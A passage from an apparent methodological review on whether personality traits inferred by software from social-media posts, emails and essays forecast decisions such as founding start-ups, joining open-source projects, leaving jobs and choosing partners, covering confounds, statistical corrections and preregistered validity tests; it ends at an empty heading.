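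To test whether traits forecast a decision, researchers need records that end before it, preferably well before, because someone about to start a company may spend months tweeting about investors. They also need people who could have made the same decision but didn't. For instance, they could score employees' personalities from posts written before 2020, then check which of them had founded a company by 2025. The study of college essays came close to this design, since applicants wrote their essays years before they graduated or dropped out. The main studies of founders, open-source developers, job changes and couples do not use it.

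### Founding a company

McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, scored the personalities of 32,732 founders from their Twitter posts. They found the founders through Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, and scored them with the same IBM service that Kern and colleagues used to study occupations. The service also scores 30 facets of the Big Five.

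Researchers compared 4,400 founders whose companies had raised over $100,000 with 6,685 employees on Twitter. The employees came from 112 occupations, including baristas, bookkeepers and nurse managers, in which few people had ever founded a company. A classifier that used only the predicted traits distinguished founders from employees with 82.5% accuracy.

All 30 facets differed significantly between the groups. The table shows eight of them. The differences are in standard deviations and come from the preprint, McCarthy, Gong and colleagues' *The Science of Startups* (2023). The last column shows how far apart the groups would have to be on a questionnaire to produce each difference, assuming that the service's errors are unrelated to being a founder and that its facet scores correlate with questionnaire scores at .33, the average for its broad traits.

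| Facet | Founders minus employees, predicted | Questionnaire difference required |
|---|---|---|
| Adventurousness (openness) | .92 | 2.8 |
| Modesty (agreeableness) | −.79 | −2.4 |
| Activity level (extraversion) | .78 | 2.4 |
| Anxiety (neuroticism) | −.77 | −2.3 |
| Trust (agreeableness) | .72 | 2.2 |
| Sympathy (agreeableness) | −.43 | −1.3 |
| Imagination (openness) | −.15 | −.5 |
| Altruism (agreeableness) | −.04 | −.1 |

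Questionnaire differences of more than two standard deviations are not credible. In the Estonian data, the ten occupations highest in openness scored only 1.11 standard deviations above the ten lowest. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* reports that broad traits typically relate to entrepreneurial outcomes with effects of about 0.2 to 0.5. Attenuation would reduce these to between 0.07 and 0.17. Single facets may differ more than broad traits, but probably not five times as much.

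Much of the gap must therefore come from something other than personality as measured by questionnaires. One likely source is the choice of employees as the comparison group. Start-up founders and baristas probably differ in age, education and income, and fewer than a quarter of the founders were women. The two groups also tweet about different things. McCarthy and colleagues define adventurousness as a preference for variety, novelty and starting new things, so a founder who announces a new product might score high just for doing the job. Executives who had never founded a company would have been a more informative comparison group.

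### Does success change how founders write?

McCarthy and colleagues do not describe excluding posts written after a company was founded. Their analysis of success includes companies founded from 1990 onwards, but Twitter only began in 2006, so for some companies every post must have been written after the founding. They argue that adult personality is stable, so any effect should run from personality to success. But a founder's language can change even if the trait does not, which would change the predicted score.

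Block, Diegel and Fisch (2023), in *How venture capital funding changes an entrepreneur's digital identity*, compared the tweets of 2,094 US entrepreneurs before and after they received venture capital. Afterwards, their language suggested more self-confidence, positive emotion and professionalism. It also seemed less authentic, especially when they had raised a lot of money. Fisch and Block (2021), in *How does entrepreneurial failure change an entrepreneur's digital identity?*, studied the tweets of 760 entrepreneurs whose ventures had failed. After the failure, the tweets became more negative and showed more signs of distress, but also more self-assurance.

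Neither study measured the Big Five, so we can't tell from them how much funding or failure would change the IBM scores. But McCarthy and colleagues' funded founders scored much lower than employees on anxiety and depression, and raising money may have lowered both scores. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that failure can affect founders' language, and suggest that future research track that language through founding, funding and sale.

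### Founders' traits and the success of their companies

McCarthy and colleagues also tested whether founders' traits were related to success among 21,187 companies. They counted a company as successful if another company had bought it, it had bought another company, or it had listed on a stock exchange. By this definition, 3,442 companies (16%) had succeeded.

Successful companies tended to have a founder who scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness. The researchers compared the highest score in each team, which tends to be higher in larger teams by chance alone. If scores were random, the expected score would be average for a sole founder, but 0.85 standard deviations above average for the highest scorer of three. Companies with three or more founders were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with one, so successful companies would have had higher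 maximum scores even if personality made no difference.

A separate analysis accounted for the number of founders and other factors, such as industry and location. The researchers sorted founders into six personality types and found three combinations of three founders that were more than twice as likely to succeed as others. In the preprint, they cited one of these, an "Engineer", a "Leader" and a "Developer", as support for the investors' saying that a start-up needs a hipster, a hacker and a hustler. They matched the Engineer to the hipster, although the occupations closest to that type were materials and chemical engineering. The other two combinations contained no hipster, and the published article no longer makes the claim.

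Six types allow 56 combinations of three, and the researchers considered 323 variables, so a few strong links could easily arise by chance. There is also less data on teams than you would expect from the number of companies. The dataset contains 26,202 founder-company pairs, so at least three-quarters of the companies had only one founder with predicted traits, and at most 12% had three.

### Joining an open-source project

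Calefato, Lanubile and Vasilescu (2019), in *A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem*, studied a decision with a clearly recorded date. The Apache Software Foundation hosts open-source projects, and outsiders can submit changes to their code. The researchers used the IBM service to score 211 people from their messages to project mailing lists. Of these, 118 had contributed at least one accepted change and 93 had only sent messages.

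A logistic regression predicted who was a contributor from the five predicted traits, the age of the project and the number of words each person had written. Openness was the only significant trait. An increase of 0.01 in openness, on the service's scale from 0 to 1, was associated with 72% higher odds of being a contributor, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 171%. The *p*-value is about .02, although the paper reports it as below .01. Correcting for testing five traits would raise it to about .10.

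Calefato and colleagues estimated the probability of contributing at 64% for people with below-average openness and 87% for everyone else. These estimates probably apply to people with particular values on the other variables. They can't be the average probabilities for the two groups, because only 56% of all participants contributed.

The full model separated contributors from non-contributors well, with an AUC of .89, but this doesn't show that personality is a good predictor. Project age had a stronger statistical link with contributing than openness did, and the researchers report no model without the traits for comparison.

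In the 2019 regression, agreeableness was far from significant as a predictor of becoming a contributor. *On Developers' Personality in Large-scale Distributed Projects* (2018), an earlier version of the study, had reported that both openness and agreeableness preceded becoming a contributor, and Novikov and colleagues repeated the claim for both traits in their review. The study also found no significant relationship between any of the traits and how many of a contributor's changes were accepted.

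The word "preceded" is also too strong, because the researchers averaged each person's score over all their months of messages, including those sent after their first accepted change. For another analysis, they separated messages from before and after people became core members of a project, and found no significant change in the traits. Splitting the messages at the first accepted change in the same way would have made the study much closer to a forecast. The researchers removed most lines of code from the messages but not discussion about code, so contributors may look more open because they discuss their own new code.

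The choice of software may matter as much as the timing. *Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research* (2021) compared general-purpose personality tools on developers' writing. The tools disagreed with one another and with the developers' self-reports, and earlier published results did not reproduce when one tool was replaced with another. A link with openness found with only one tool therefore needs to be tested with others.

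### Leaving a job

*Predicting Job-Hopping Motive of Candidates Using Answers to Open-ended Interview Questions* (Jayaratne and Jayatilleke, 2020) used text from 45,899 job applicants who had completed an online chat interview. But the study has no data on whether anyone left a job, whereas the research on MBA graduates measured how long their first jobs lasted.

The applicants rated statements such as "people should move from company to company often". The researchers, who worked for the company that sold the interview software, trained a model to predict these ratings from the interview answers. Its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at .35 among applicants whose data was not used in training.

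Jayaratne and Jayatilleke then compared the predicted motive with predicted personality traits from the HEXACO model, which resembles the Big Five but adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility. The predicted motive correlated at .25 with predicted openness and at −.09 with predicted agreeableness. They took this as confirmation of earlier research on personality and turnover. But they computed both the traits and the motive from the same answers, so anything that affects both models, such as vocabulary or a favourite topic, can make the two scores correlate.

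If the model measured openness perfectly, and the errors in the predicted motive were unrelated to openness, then openness would have to correlate with the rated motive at .71 to produce a correlation of .25, because the predicted and rated motives correlate at .35 (.71 × .35 = .25). Traits and attitudes usually correlate far more weakly than .71, so the shared text probably accounts for most of the .25.

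The results for the other traits fit earlier research less well. Jayaratne and Jayatilleke cite a study of call centre workers in which conscientious people were less likely to leave and extraverts were more likely to. In their own results, neither predicted trait was linked to the predicted motive.

The rated motive is itself only weakly related to behaviour. In the study that introduced the scale, its two halves correlated at .08 and .10 with the number of jobs people had voluntarily left. If a text-based score correlates at .35 with the scale, its expected correlation with jobs left is at most about .035, and detecting that would take about 6,400 people. The company had answers from several times that many applicants, written before they started the job. Recording who was hired and who later left would have allowed the researchers to test whether the score predicts leaving, and they agree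 that this follow-up is needed.

### Choosing a partner or friends

In *Birds of a Feather Do Flock Together* (2017), Youyou and colleagues compared the traits of romantic partners and of friends, predicted separately from Facebook Likes and from language. Correlations ranged from .20 to .47 between partners (sample of 1,101) and from .12 to .31 between friends (sample of 46,483). Self-reported traits showed weak to negligible similarity, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2017).

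These people were already couples or friends, so the results describe existing relationships rather than forecast new ones. Partners may have chosen each other because they were similar, or grown more alike since. Researchers also disagree about whether the similarity is in their personalities.

Youyou and colleagues believe that couples and friends do have similar personalities, and that questionnaires hide the similarity because people tend to judge themselves against those around them. A fairly tidy man who lives with an extremely tidy woman may call himself messy, although most people would find them both tidy. A model avoids this problem because it applies the same weights to everyone. David Stillwell, one of the researchers, makes this argument in the Association for Psychological Science's *Couples, Friends Show Similarity in Personality Traits After All*.

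A simple model shows that a small tendency of this kind would be enough. Let T₁ and T₂ be the partners' true traits, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. If each partner subtracts a fraction *k* of the other's trait when rating themselves, their self-ratings are

Q₁ = T₁ − kT₂ and Q₂ = T₂ − kT₁

The covariance of these self-ratings is ρ(1 + k²) − 2k, so they are uncorrelated when

ρ = 2k / (1 + k²)

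With *k* at .15, self-ratings would completely hide a true correlation of .29.

But partners could also get similar predicted traits because they share interests and ways of speaking. They may Like the same local restaurant, follow the same bands and write about the same holiday. Youyou and colleagues note that friends and spouses tend to be alike in age, education, religion and attitudes, all of which can affect Likes and language. If age explained a quarter of the variance in a predicted trait and partners' ages correlated at .80, age alone would produce a correlation of .20 between their scores.

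The lack of similarity on questionnaires doesn't establish whether partners have similar personalities. If a model's scores correlate at .40 with questionnaire scores, 84% of the variance in the model's scores is unrelated to the questionnaire trait. If partners correlated at .36 on that remainder, their predicted traits would correlate at about .30, even if their questionnaire scores were unrelated. The remainder could contain true personality that self-ratings miss, as Youyou and colleagues argue, or shared interests and background.

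Other questionnaire research suggests that comparison with a partner does not fully explain the result. PsyPost's *Honesty and openness are the primary personality traits that long-term couples share* describes studies in which couples showed little similarity on the Big Five but some on HEXACO traits. If people rated themselves against their partners on every trait, questionnaires should hide similarity in those HEXACO traits too, but people may make such comparisons only for some traits.

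*An exploratory study of perceived and actual similarity in extraversion* compared 30 pairs of friends among Japanese female students with 30 random pairs. On questionnaires, the friends differed in the Big Five about as much as the random pairs did, but their moral attitudes, such as how they judged bad manners, were noticeably more alike. The sample is too small to rule out modest similarity in personality, but the result fits the idea that friends share attitudes, from which a model might wrongly infer shared traits.

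One way to separate the explanations is to correlate one partner's Likes-based score with the other's language-based score. Then liking the same pages could not directly produce the similarity, although couples may also write about what they Like. Deleting shared Likes instead would make even partners with truly similar personalities look different.

Records from before the partners met would be even better, since they can't reflect shared holidays or habits picked up from each other. Researchers could predict the traits of new dating-site members from their older posts, then check whether members with similar scores were more likely to become couples than other pairs of the same age, education and region. That would test whether predicted traits forecast whom people choose as partners, though similar scores could still reflect shared interests rather than personality.

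## What besides personality could produce the links?

In several of these studies, predicted traits correlate with outcomes more strongly than attenuation should allow, possibly because the scores partly reflect something other than personality. Age, what a person posts about and the rater's general impression can all produce such a link, and researchers need a different test for each.

### Age, sex and social class

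Posts, photographs and spending records reveal a good deal about age, sex and social class, which are related to many outcomes. Suppose that a predicted trait correlates at .40 with the true trait and at .50 with age. Age correlates at .40 with an outcome, such as savings, but the true trait is unrelated to both age and savings. With each variable rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the predicted trait is

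P = .40T + .50A + U

Here T is the true trait, A is age and U is a remainder unrelated to anything else. The correlation between the predicted trait and the outcome Y is then

r(P, Y) = .40 × 0 + .50 × .40 = .20

The predicted trait therefore correlates with savings at .20, although the true trait has no link with savings. Attenuation would reduce a real link of .20 to .08, so the false link looks much stronger than a real one would. The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The predicted trait correlates with the true trait at .40, which is typical, and adding it to a regression that already contains the true trait raises the variance explained by 4.8 percentage points, which a researcher could easily report as incremental validity.

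A model could pick up age this way if age and the trait were related among the people in its training data but not among the people it scores. A model that imitates strangers' impressions, or a language model not trained on scored examples, could also apply a stereotype about older people.

When age and the trait really are related, even an ideally fitted model exaggerates the relation. A regression's errors are uncorrelated with every feature it uses. If posts fully reveal a person's age, the predicted trait must therefore have the same covariance with age as the questionnaire trait has. But predictions vary less than questionnaire scores do. If the two correlate at R, the standard deviation of the predictions is only R times that of the questionnaire, which gives

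r(P, A) = r(T, A) / R

If the predicted and questionnaire versions of a trait have an agreement of .40, a correlation of .10 between the questionnaire version and age becomes .25 for the predicted version. Researchers can check for this by correlating both versions with age, sex and education. If the predicted version correlates much more strongly with these characteristics, they may be the source of its links with outcomes.

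### What statistical controls miss

In the savings example, holding age constant completely removes the false link only if researchers measure age without error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .40, left a correlation of .33. Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the ratings as the control and found a significant false link 92% of the time.

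The table shows the same reasoning for the savings example. The last two columns give the chance that a researcher who controls for age would still find a significant link.

| Reliability of the age measure | Correlation left after control | False positives, 1,000 people | False positives, 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | .00 | 5% | 5% |
| .90 | .02 | 12% | 69% |
| .80 | .05 | 33% | Over 99% |
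| .60 | .09 | 82% | Over 99% |

A larger sample makes the error more likely because it makes whatever the control missed easier to detect. This especially matters for studies of predicted traits, which often have tens of thousands of participants.

Age is easy to measure accurately when people give their date of birth. Social class is much harder to measure because income, education and neighbourhood each capture only part of it. Controls that software infers from a photograph, like those in the study of MBA graduates, are even noisier.

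Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for each measure's unreliability. A researcher who doesn't know how reliable a control is can still calculate the reliability at which it would explain the whole link. This threshold is the product of the control's correlations with the predicted trait and the outcome, divided by the correlation between those two. In the row for a reliability of .80, the noisy age measure correlates at .447 with the predicted trait and .358 with savings, so the threshold is .447 × .358 / .20, or .80. If the control's reliability could plausibly be that low, the link that remains after adjusting for it is no evidence for the trait.

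Controls can also remove part of a real effect. If conscientious people earn more partly because they stay in education longer, holding education constant removes that part of the link between conscientiousness and income. Researchers should therefore report the link with and without such a control.

### The outcome in the text

People write about their jobs, illnesses and purchases, so the text used to predict their personality may also state the outcome. The formula for age applies here too. Suppose a questionnaire trait correlates at .20 with being a teacher, and everyone's posts make clear whether they teach. If an ideally fitted model's predictions correlate at .40 with the questionnaire trait, they will correlate at .20/.40, or .50, with being a teacher. If the posts revealed nothing about teaching except through the trait, that correlation would be .08. The model agrees equally well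 with the questionnaire in both cases, so the stronger link to teaching doesn't mean the model measures the trait better.

Researchers can test whether the link comes from words that reveal a person's job. They use a separate sample to find the words that best distinguish teachers from other people, delete those words from everyone's posts, refit the trait model and score people again. If agreement with the questionnaire stays at .40 but the correlation with teaching drops from .50 towards .08, the deleted words reflected the job rather than the trait. If both correlations fall, the result is ambiguous, because some words reflect both the job and the trait. For example, an open person may write about art because of their personality and also because they teach it.

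It is hard to delete every word that hints at an occupation. Without "pupils" and "homework", a teacher's posts still mention long summer holidays. Researchers could remove whole topics instead of single words, using groups like the 2,000 clusters of words that tend to occur together, which Park and colleagues used software to find in Facebook vocabulary. They should then train a new model to identify teachers from the remaining text. If it does so far better than questionnaire traits can, the text still contains direct clues to the job. For brands, the equivalent is to leave out the whole product category.

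Sometimes the data allow researchers to separate the text more cleanly from the outcome it is used to predict. Calefato and colleagues' study of open-source developers used emails and code from the same project, but the developers took part in two projects on average. For many of them, the researchers could have estimated personality from emails to one project and used contributions to another as the outcome. Developers who discuss code a lot may do so in every project, but the emails would not be about the contributions being predicted.

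### One source for the trait and the outcome

Shared-source bias can arise even when the text never mentions the outcome. A supervisor who likes an employee may rate that person as both conscientious and productive. The same can happen when software scores the trait and the outcome from the same text, as in the study of job-hopping motives. If a general impression of the writer accounts for 20% of the variance in each of two ratings, the ratings will correlate at .20 even if they have nothing else in common.

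Researchers can estimate this bias by having one rater score the trait and another score the outcome, then comparing the correlation with the one found when a single rater scores both. The two raters should also see different material, because the same well-written paragraph may influence both scores.

Taking outcomes from separate records, such as payroll data or a university's register of grades, avoids the problem of a shared rater but not the other problems. Someone's occupation is just as easy to guess from their posts, and just as closely related to their age, when it comes from payroll records as when they report it themselves.

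### Overlap among the predicted traits

Park and colleagues' predicted traits correlated with each other more strongly than the questionnaire traits did (.29 compared with .19), even though attenuation should have weakened their correlations. If each predicted trait were just the questionnaire trait plus its own random error, the average correlation would be only about .03 (.38 × .38 × .19). Most of the .29 must therefore come from something else that the predicted scores share.

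If a single characteristic were responsible, it would correlate at about .5 with each predicted trait. A correlation of only .16 between that characteristic and an outcome would then give every predicted trait a link of .08 with the outcome. A real correlation of .20 between a trait and the outcome would produce a link of the same size after attenuation.

General favourability could produce the links. Polite, cheerful writing might raise a person's scores on all the desirable traits, much as swearing lowered scores for both agreeableness and conscientiousness in Park and colleagues' model. Each score would then be related to any outcome that goes with a pleasant tone, such as life satisfaction.

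Favourability doesn't explain every case of overlap between predicted traits. Calefato and colleagues found that two combinations of the five predicted traits accounted for 72% of the variance between developers. The figure would be about 51% if all five traits correlated at .19, the average among Park and colleagues' questionnaire traits. Predicted conscientiousness correlated at +.58 with predicted neuroticism, whereas conscientious people usually score lower on neuroticism in questionnaires. One group of 55 developers scored above average on all five traits, including neuroticism. A favourable impression should lower neuroticism, so these scores probably share something else, perhaps a feature of how people write to software projects.

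Novikov and colleagues report that, in two other studies, predicted traits often correlated more strongly with other traits than with the questionnaire version of the same trait. They suggest the predicted scores may no longer have quite the same meaning as the original traits.

Putting all five predicted traits into one regression only partly solves the problem. Each score is a noisy measure of whatever the five share, so controlling for the other four leaves some of it behind, just as controlling for the heat ratings did with temperature. A more informative test is whether the outcome is more closely related to the intended trait than to the other four. If a shared characteristic produced the links, all five would be similar in strength, though their signs could differ.

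### Questionnaires written from an astrology book

A measure can predict outcomes well even if the theory behind its scales is wrong. In *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models* (2026), Monsa, Zohar and Arzy had GPT-4 write two questionnaires, one based on the personality disorders in the DSM-5, a standard psychiatric manual, and the other on an astrology textbook's descriptions of the zodiac signs. They gave both to 600 people, along with a Big Five questionnaire.

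Both new questionnaires predicted outcomes such as depression, anxiety and well-being about as well as the Big Five did, according to the publisher's press release, which Therapy Toronto reprinted as *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses*. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* also reports similar results for many life outcomes, but says the astrology questionnaire did worse on mental health.

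Participants rated how well statements about character described them, and their answers are informative whichever sign a textbook links the statements with, so this result is not evidence for astrology. The answers did not support the textbook's groupings. Traits it assigns to the fire signs, for instance, did not go together. TechRadar reports that the statements instead formed broader patterns similar to established personality dimensions. If participants also reported the outcomes themselves, the same answering habits would have affected both sets of answers and improved the predictions from all three questionnaires.

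A predicted score for one trait can partly measure another. For example, a score labelled "conscientiousness" might predict health because it also reflects neuroticism. The link would then be due to personality, but not to the trait in the label. The score's correlation with health can't show this, but a test of discriminant validity could.

### Predicting the outcome without a trait

A model can also predict the outcome directly from the text, without estimating personality. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, did this with essays that British children born in one week of 1958 wrote at age 11. The essays were about 250 words long, on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into 1,536 numbers and added several hundred measures of vocabulary, sentiment, readability and errors. A combination of statistical models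 then used these to predict how far each child would go in education.

The table shows how much of the variance in education at age 33 each source of information explained among people the models had not been trained on.

| Information | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Essay at age 11 | 26% |
| Teachers' assessments at age 11 | 29% |
| Genetic scores | 19% |
| Essay, teachers and genetic scores together | 38% |
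| Parents' education | 12% |
| Height | 3% |

A few minutes of a child's writing was more informative than the parents' education and nearly as informative as teachers' assessments. Little of this seems to have come from personality. The essays explained 57% of the variance in general cognitive ability, but only 8% in motivation at school and 3% in internalising behaviour, such as anxiety and withdrawal. Even if motivation correlated at .40 with later education, an essay score that worked only by measuring motivation would explain about 1% of the variance in education. Two measures of vocabulary variety were among the ten features the models used most consistently. Some children may also have written about plans to go to university.

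A personality model applied to the same essays could easily pick up some of this information. If the direct prediction makes the best possible use of the text, then for any score P computed from that text

r(P, Y) = r(P, D) × r(D, Y)

where D is the direct prediction and Y the outcome. In Wolfram's data, r(D, Y) is about .51. A "conscientiousness" score would therefore need to correlate at only .39 with the direct prediction to correlate at .20 with education. A preference for long words might be enough.

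A model trained to predict an outcome directly from the text is a useful baseline. If it predicts the outcome far better than questionnaire traits do, the text contains a lot of other information that could leak into a predicted trait. The baseline also shows whether the trait is useful for forecasting. In the study of college essays, for example, a model trained on graduation predicted it better than the scores for seven personal qualities did. Simple features such as essay length are also useful baselines. Wolfram's full models often predicted outcomes five to ten times as well as length alone, so their predictions did not depend only on how much the children wrote.

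Comparing a predicted trait with a direct prediction of the outcome can't settle whether the trait is valid. Both scores come from the same text, so the trait can't add anything to an ideal direct model, even if it measures personality perfectly. If the trait's link to the outcome disappears when a researcher holds the direct prediction constant, that doesn't explain why the link existed.

### Outcomes that should show no link

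The 3% for height corresponds to a correlation of about .17. This is as strong as the median link between a Big Five trait and a life outcome in Stewart and colleagues' data, even though height does not measure personality. Sex and childhood circumstances could each help explain why height is linked to education.

Researchers can use such variables to detect an unwanted influence. If a predicted trait correlates with height among people of the same sex, but the questionnaire trait does not, the predicted score probably reflects childhood circumstances or something related to them. To test whether age influences the predictions, researchers could use the need for reading glasses. In the savings example, if needing glasses correlated at .60 with age, it would correlate at .30 with the predicted trait and not at all with the true trait.

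The variable has to be related to the suspected influence. Month of birth should have nothing to do with conscientiousness, but it also has little to do with social class, so finding no link with it would do almost nothing to rule out class as an explanation.

### Correcting the estimates with a questionnaire subsample

If some of the people have also answered a questionnaire, researchers can correct the estimated link without knowing which influence distorted it. The distortion can be serious. When *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) compared methods on several real datasets, treating a model's predictions as real measurements gave a confidence interval that missed the true value on every one.

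Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, describe a correction called Predict-Then-Debias. Researchers first estimate the link with the predicted trait among the many people who have no questionnaire score. In the subsample with both scores, they measure how far the questionnaire's link differs from the predicted trait's link, then add this difference to the first estimate:

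corrected link = predicted (large group) + [questionnaire (subsample) − predicted (subsample)]

Suppose that 20,000 people have predicted traits and a random 1,000 of them also take a questionnaire. As in the savings example, the predicted trait correlates with the outcome at .20 in the large group. In the subsample, the correlation with the outcome is .19 for the predicted trait and .01 for the questionnaire trait. The corrected estimate is .20 + (.01 − .19), or .02, so the correction removes almost all of the false link.

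This simple version can do more harm than good when predictions are weak. With an agreement of .40, the variance of the corrected estimate would be about 25% higher than if the researchers had ignored the predictions and used only the 1,000 questionnaires. Kluger and colleagues therefore multiply both of the predicted trait's links by a weight chosen to minimise the variance, here about .38. When the subsample is a simple random one, the variance relative to using the questionnaires alone is

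1 − (1 − π)ρ²

where π is the share of people with questionnaires and ρ measures how closely the errors of the two estimates move together. For weak links, ρ is roughly the agreement between the predicted and questionnaire traits. With an agreement of .40 and 5% of people in the subsample, the variance falls by 15%. The 19,000 predictions are then worth about as much as 180 more questionnaires. If the agreement were .90, they would be worth about 3,300.

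The method makes no assumption about how good the predictions are, but it does make demands on the sample:

- Everyone must come from the same population, and the people in the subsample can't be the ones whose data trained the model.
- Among people with the same observed data, those with and without questionnaires must not differ systematically in the trait.
- The researchers must know each person's probability of selection.
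- Every kind of person must have some chance of being in either group.

Researchers can meet the conditions on selection by drawing the subsample at random. Volunteers who take a personality test for fun don't meet those conditions, and a sample drawn at random is no longer random if many of the people in it refuse. In the study of MBA graduates, giving a questionnaire to a few thousand graduates chosen at random could have shown how much of the pay gap was due to the traits.

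Older corrections for measurement error don't need a subsample, but they assume that the error is unrelated to the outcome once the true value is known. Kluger and colleagues' method doesn't assume this, which matters here because age, content and favourability all make the error depend on the outcome.

The corrected figure estimates the link between the outcome and the trait as measured by the questionnaire. It still includes the questionnaire's noise and, if people report the outcome themselves, the effect of their answering habits. The correction doesn't improve anyone's individual score, so an employer could use it to study applicants in general but not to choose between two of them.

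## How should the expected links be specified before a test?

No single outcome can show whether a score measures conscientiousness, because the trait is not the same as good grades, prompt payment or any other one behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that researchers should test such a measure through the trait's nomological network, the laws that connect the trait to other traits and to observable things.

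"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a hypothetical test that might measure proneness to anxiety. It correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That result would also fit a test of academic ambition. But the test also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at .68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. Academic ambition should be related to social class and vocational aim, yet the test's correlations with both are negligible. These negligible correlations rule out academic ambition as the explanation, which the positive correlations could not do alone.

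A network can also connect groups that seem to have little in common. On an MMPI scale built to identify psychopathic personality, hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters, and professional actors scored high too. Cronbach and Meehl report that MMPI experts asked to predict the hunters' results always named this scale, one other scale or both. Cronbach and Meehl insist that researchers spell out the network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers do this, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

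### Why "the groups differ" tests so little

Cronbach and Meehl accept group differences as evidence when theory leads researchers to expect them. For instance, a scale of attitudes to the church should separate churchgoers from other people, and it would count heavily against the scale if it didn't. Studies of predicted traits have often reported only that two groups differ on most traits. In one case, followers of BMW and Mercedes-Benz differed on 15 of 17 scales.

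In a large sample, that claim can hardly fail. Suppose 10,000 followers of each of two brands differ by just 0.05 standard deviations on each of 17 scales, in directions no theory predicts. Each difference has a 94% chance of being significant at the 5% level, so about 16 of the 17 would be. Almost any two groups differ this much in age, region or income, so scores that reflect only those differences, and not personality, could also pass.

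Naming the directions in advance makes the test harder to pass, since coin tosses would get all five directions right only one time in 32. Naming the sizes makes it harder still, and sizes need an upper limit as well as a lower one. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a test can match a group too well. An intelligence item that correlated at .95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because it would measure little besides age. The start-up founders' predicted adventurousness would have failed because it implied a questionnaire difference of 2.8 standard deviations, which is above any upper limit someone would have set beforehand.

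### Writing the specification

In this invented example, researchers want to test a model that estimates conscientiousness from posts. Its scores correlate at .40 with questionnaire scores, and the researchers can score 5,000 people. They register everything in the table except the last column, which holds the results.

| Outcome | Questionnaire link | Expected link for predicted trait | Expected link if the score reflects education | Observed |
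|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −.25 | −.10 | −.05 | −.08 |
| University grades | .20 | .08 | .15 | .11 |
| Smoking | −.20 | −.08 | −.10 | −.06 |
| Museum visits | .00 | .00 | .12 | .08 |
| Height, among people of the same sex | .00 | .00 | .05 | .01 |

Researchers first choose outcomes with a known link to conscientiousness, taken from records other than the posts used to infer the trait. They then add outcomes that should be unrelated to conscientiousness but related to a likely source of error. For example, museum visits are related to openness and education, and height is related to childhood circumstances.

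For each outcome, researchers write down the expected sign and size of the link and the evidence for both. Large replications are the best source, because original studies tend to overstate effects. Where no good figures exist, several experts can propose values independently, as *Quantifying Construct Validity* (Westen and Rosenthal, 2003) suggests, so that researchers can see how far the experts agree. Language models may also help. Austin, Crawley and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini propose correlations for nine scales and subscales for which experts had already made predictions. The models' proposals agreed strongly with the experts' and were roughly as accurate. However, the models' training data may have included some of the published results, so an outcome that nobody has studied would be a harder test.

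Next, the researchers multiply each questionnaire link by the agreement of .40 to allow for attenuation. That agreement should be estimated from people and text like those in the new study.

The researchers also decide on the smallest link that would matter. Here they choose .04, half of the link they expect for grades. The result for each outcome then depends on where the 95% confidence interval lies:

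- If the whole interval is beyond .04 in the expected direction, the result supports the measure.
- If the whole interval falls short of .04, the prediction has failed, even if the link is statistically significant.
- If the interval includes .04, the result is inconclusive.

A prediction of no link is supported if the interval lies entirely between −.04 and .04, and it fails if the interval lies entirely outside that range. These rules require large samples. A test needs about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of showing that a true link of .08 exceeds .04, four times as many as it needs to show that the link exceeds zero.

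Some traits are too broad for a single prediction. The founders' predicted scores were high on trust but low on modesty, which are both facets of agreeableness, so a prediction for overall agreeableness would have hidden two opposite differences. Predictions for facets need their own evidence, including how well the model agrees with questionnaires on each facet, which researchers seldom know precisely. Only 348 of Park and colleagues' test users had completed a facet questionnaire, so a correlation of .30 would have a margin of error of about .10 either way. *50 Facets of a Trait* attributes the growing popularity of facets to their correlations with outcomes, but finds that evidence for the quality of facet measures is still lacking in many respects. Testing 30 facets without predictions would also produce one or two significant links by chance.

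The specification should say how the study will test the predicted trait against a rival explanation. One way is to require that the links stay above .04 when the researchers hold age and sex constant. Another is to write a second set of expected correlations for the rival, like the education column in the table. Bombel, Mihura and Meyer used this second approach in *An Examination of the Construct Validity of the Rorschach Mutuality of Autonomy*. They set out two competing accounts of what a scale based on the Rorschach inkblot test measures, then checked each against the scale's correlations with 15 other variables among 100 clinical cases.

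When a prediction fails, the problem may be the model, the outcome measure or the theory. Researchers can better tell these apart if some participants also answer a personality questionnaire. If conscientiousness measured by the questionnaire correlates with grades at about .20 but the model's predicted conscientiousness correlates below .04, the model is probably at fault. If neither is related to grades, researchers should recheck the outcome measure or the earlier studies.

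Finally, the researchers register the whole plan publicly before scoring anyone. The plan should identify the exact version of the model, since a later version would give different scores, and state how they will code each outcome. *The Danish Version of the 20-Item Prosopagnosia Index (PI20)* gives a partial example. Before collecting data, the researchers registered that scores on this face blindness questionnaire would be related to memory for faces, unrelated to memory for cars, and more strongly related to the first than to the second. They did not specify how large these correlations would be. Without a limit on how large a correlation still counts as "unrelated", a small sample could seem to confirm that prediction by missing a real link.

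### Measuring the fit

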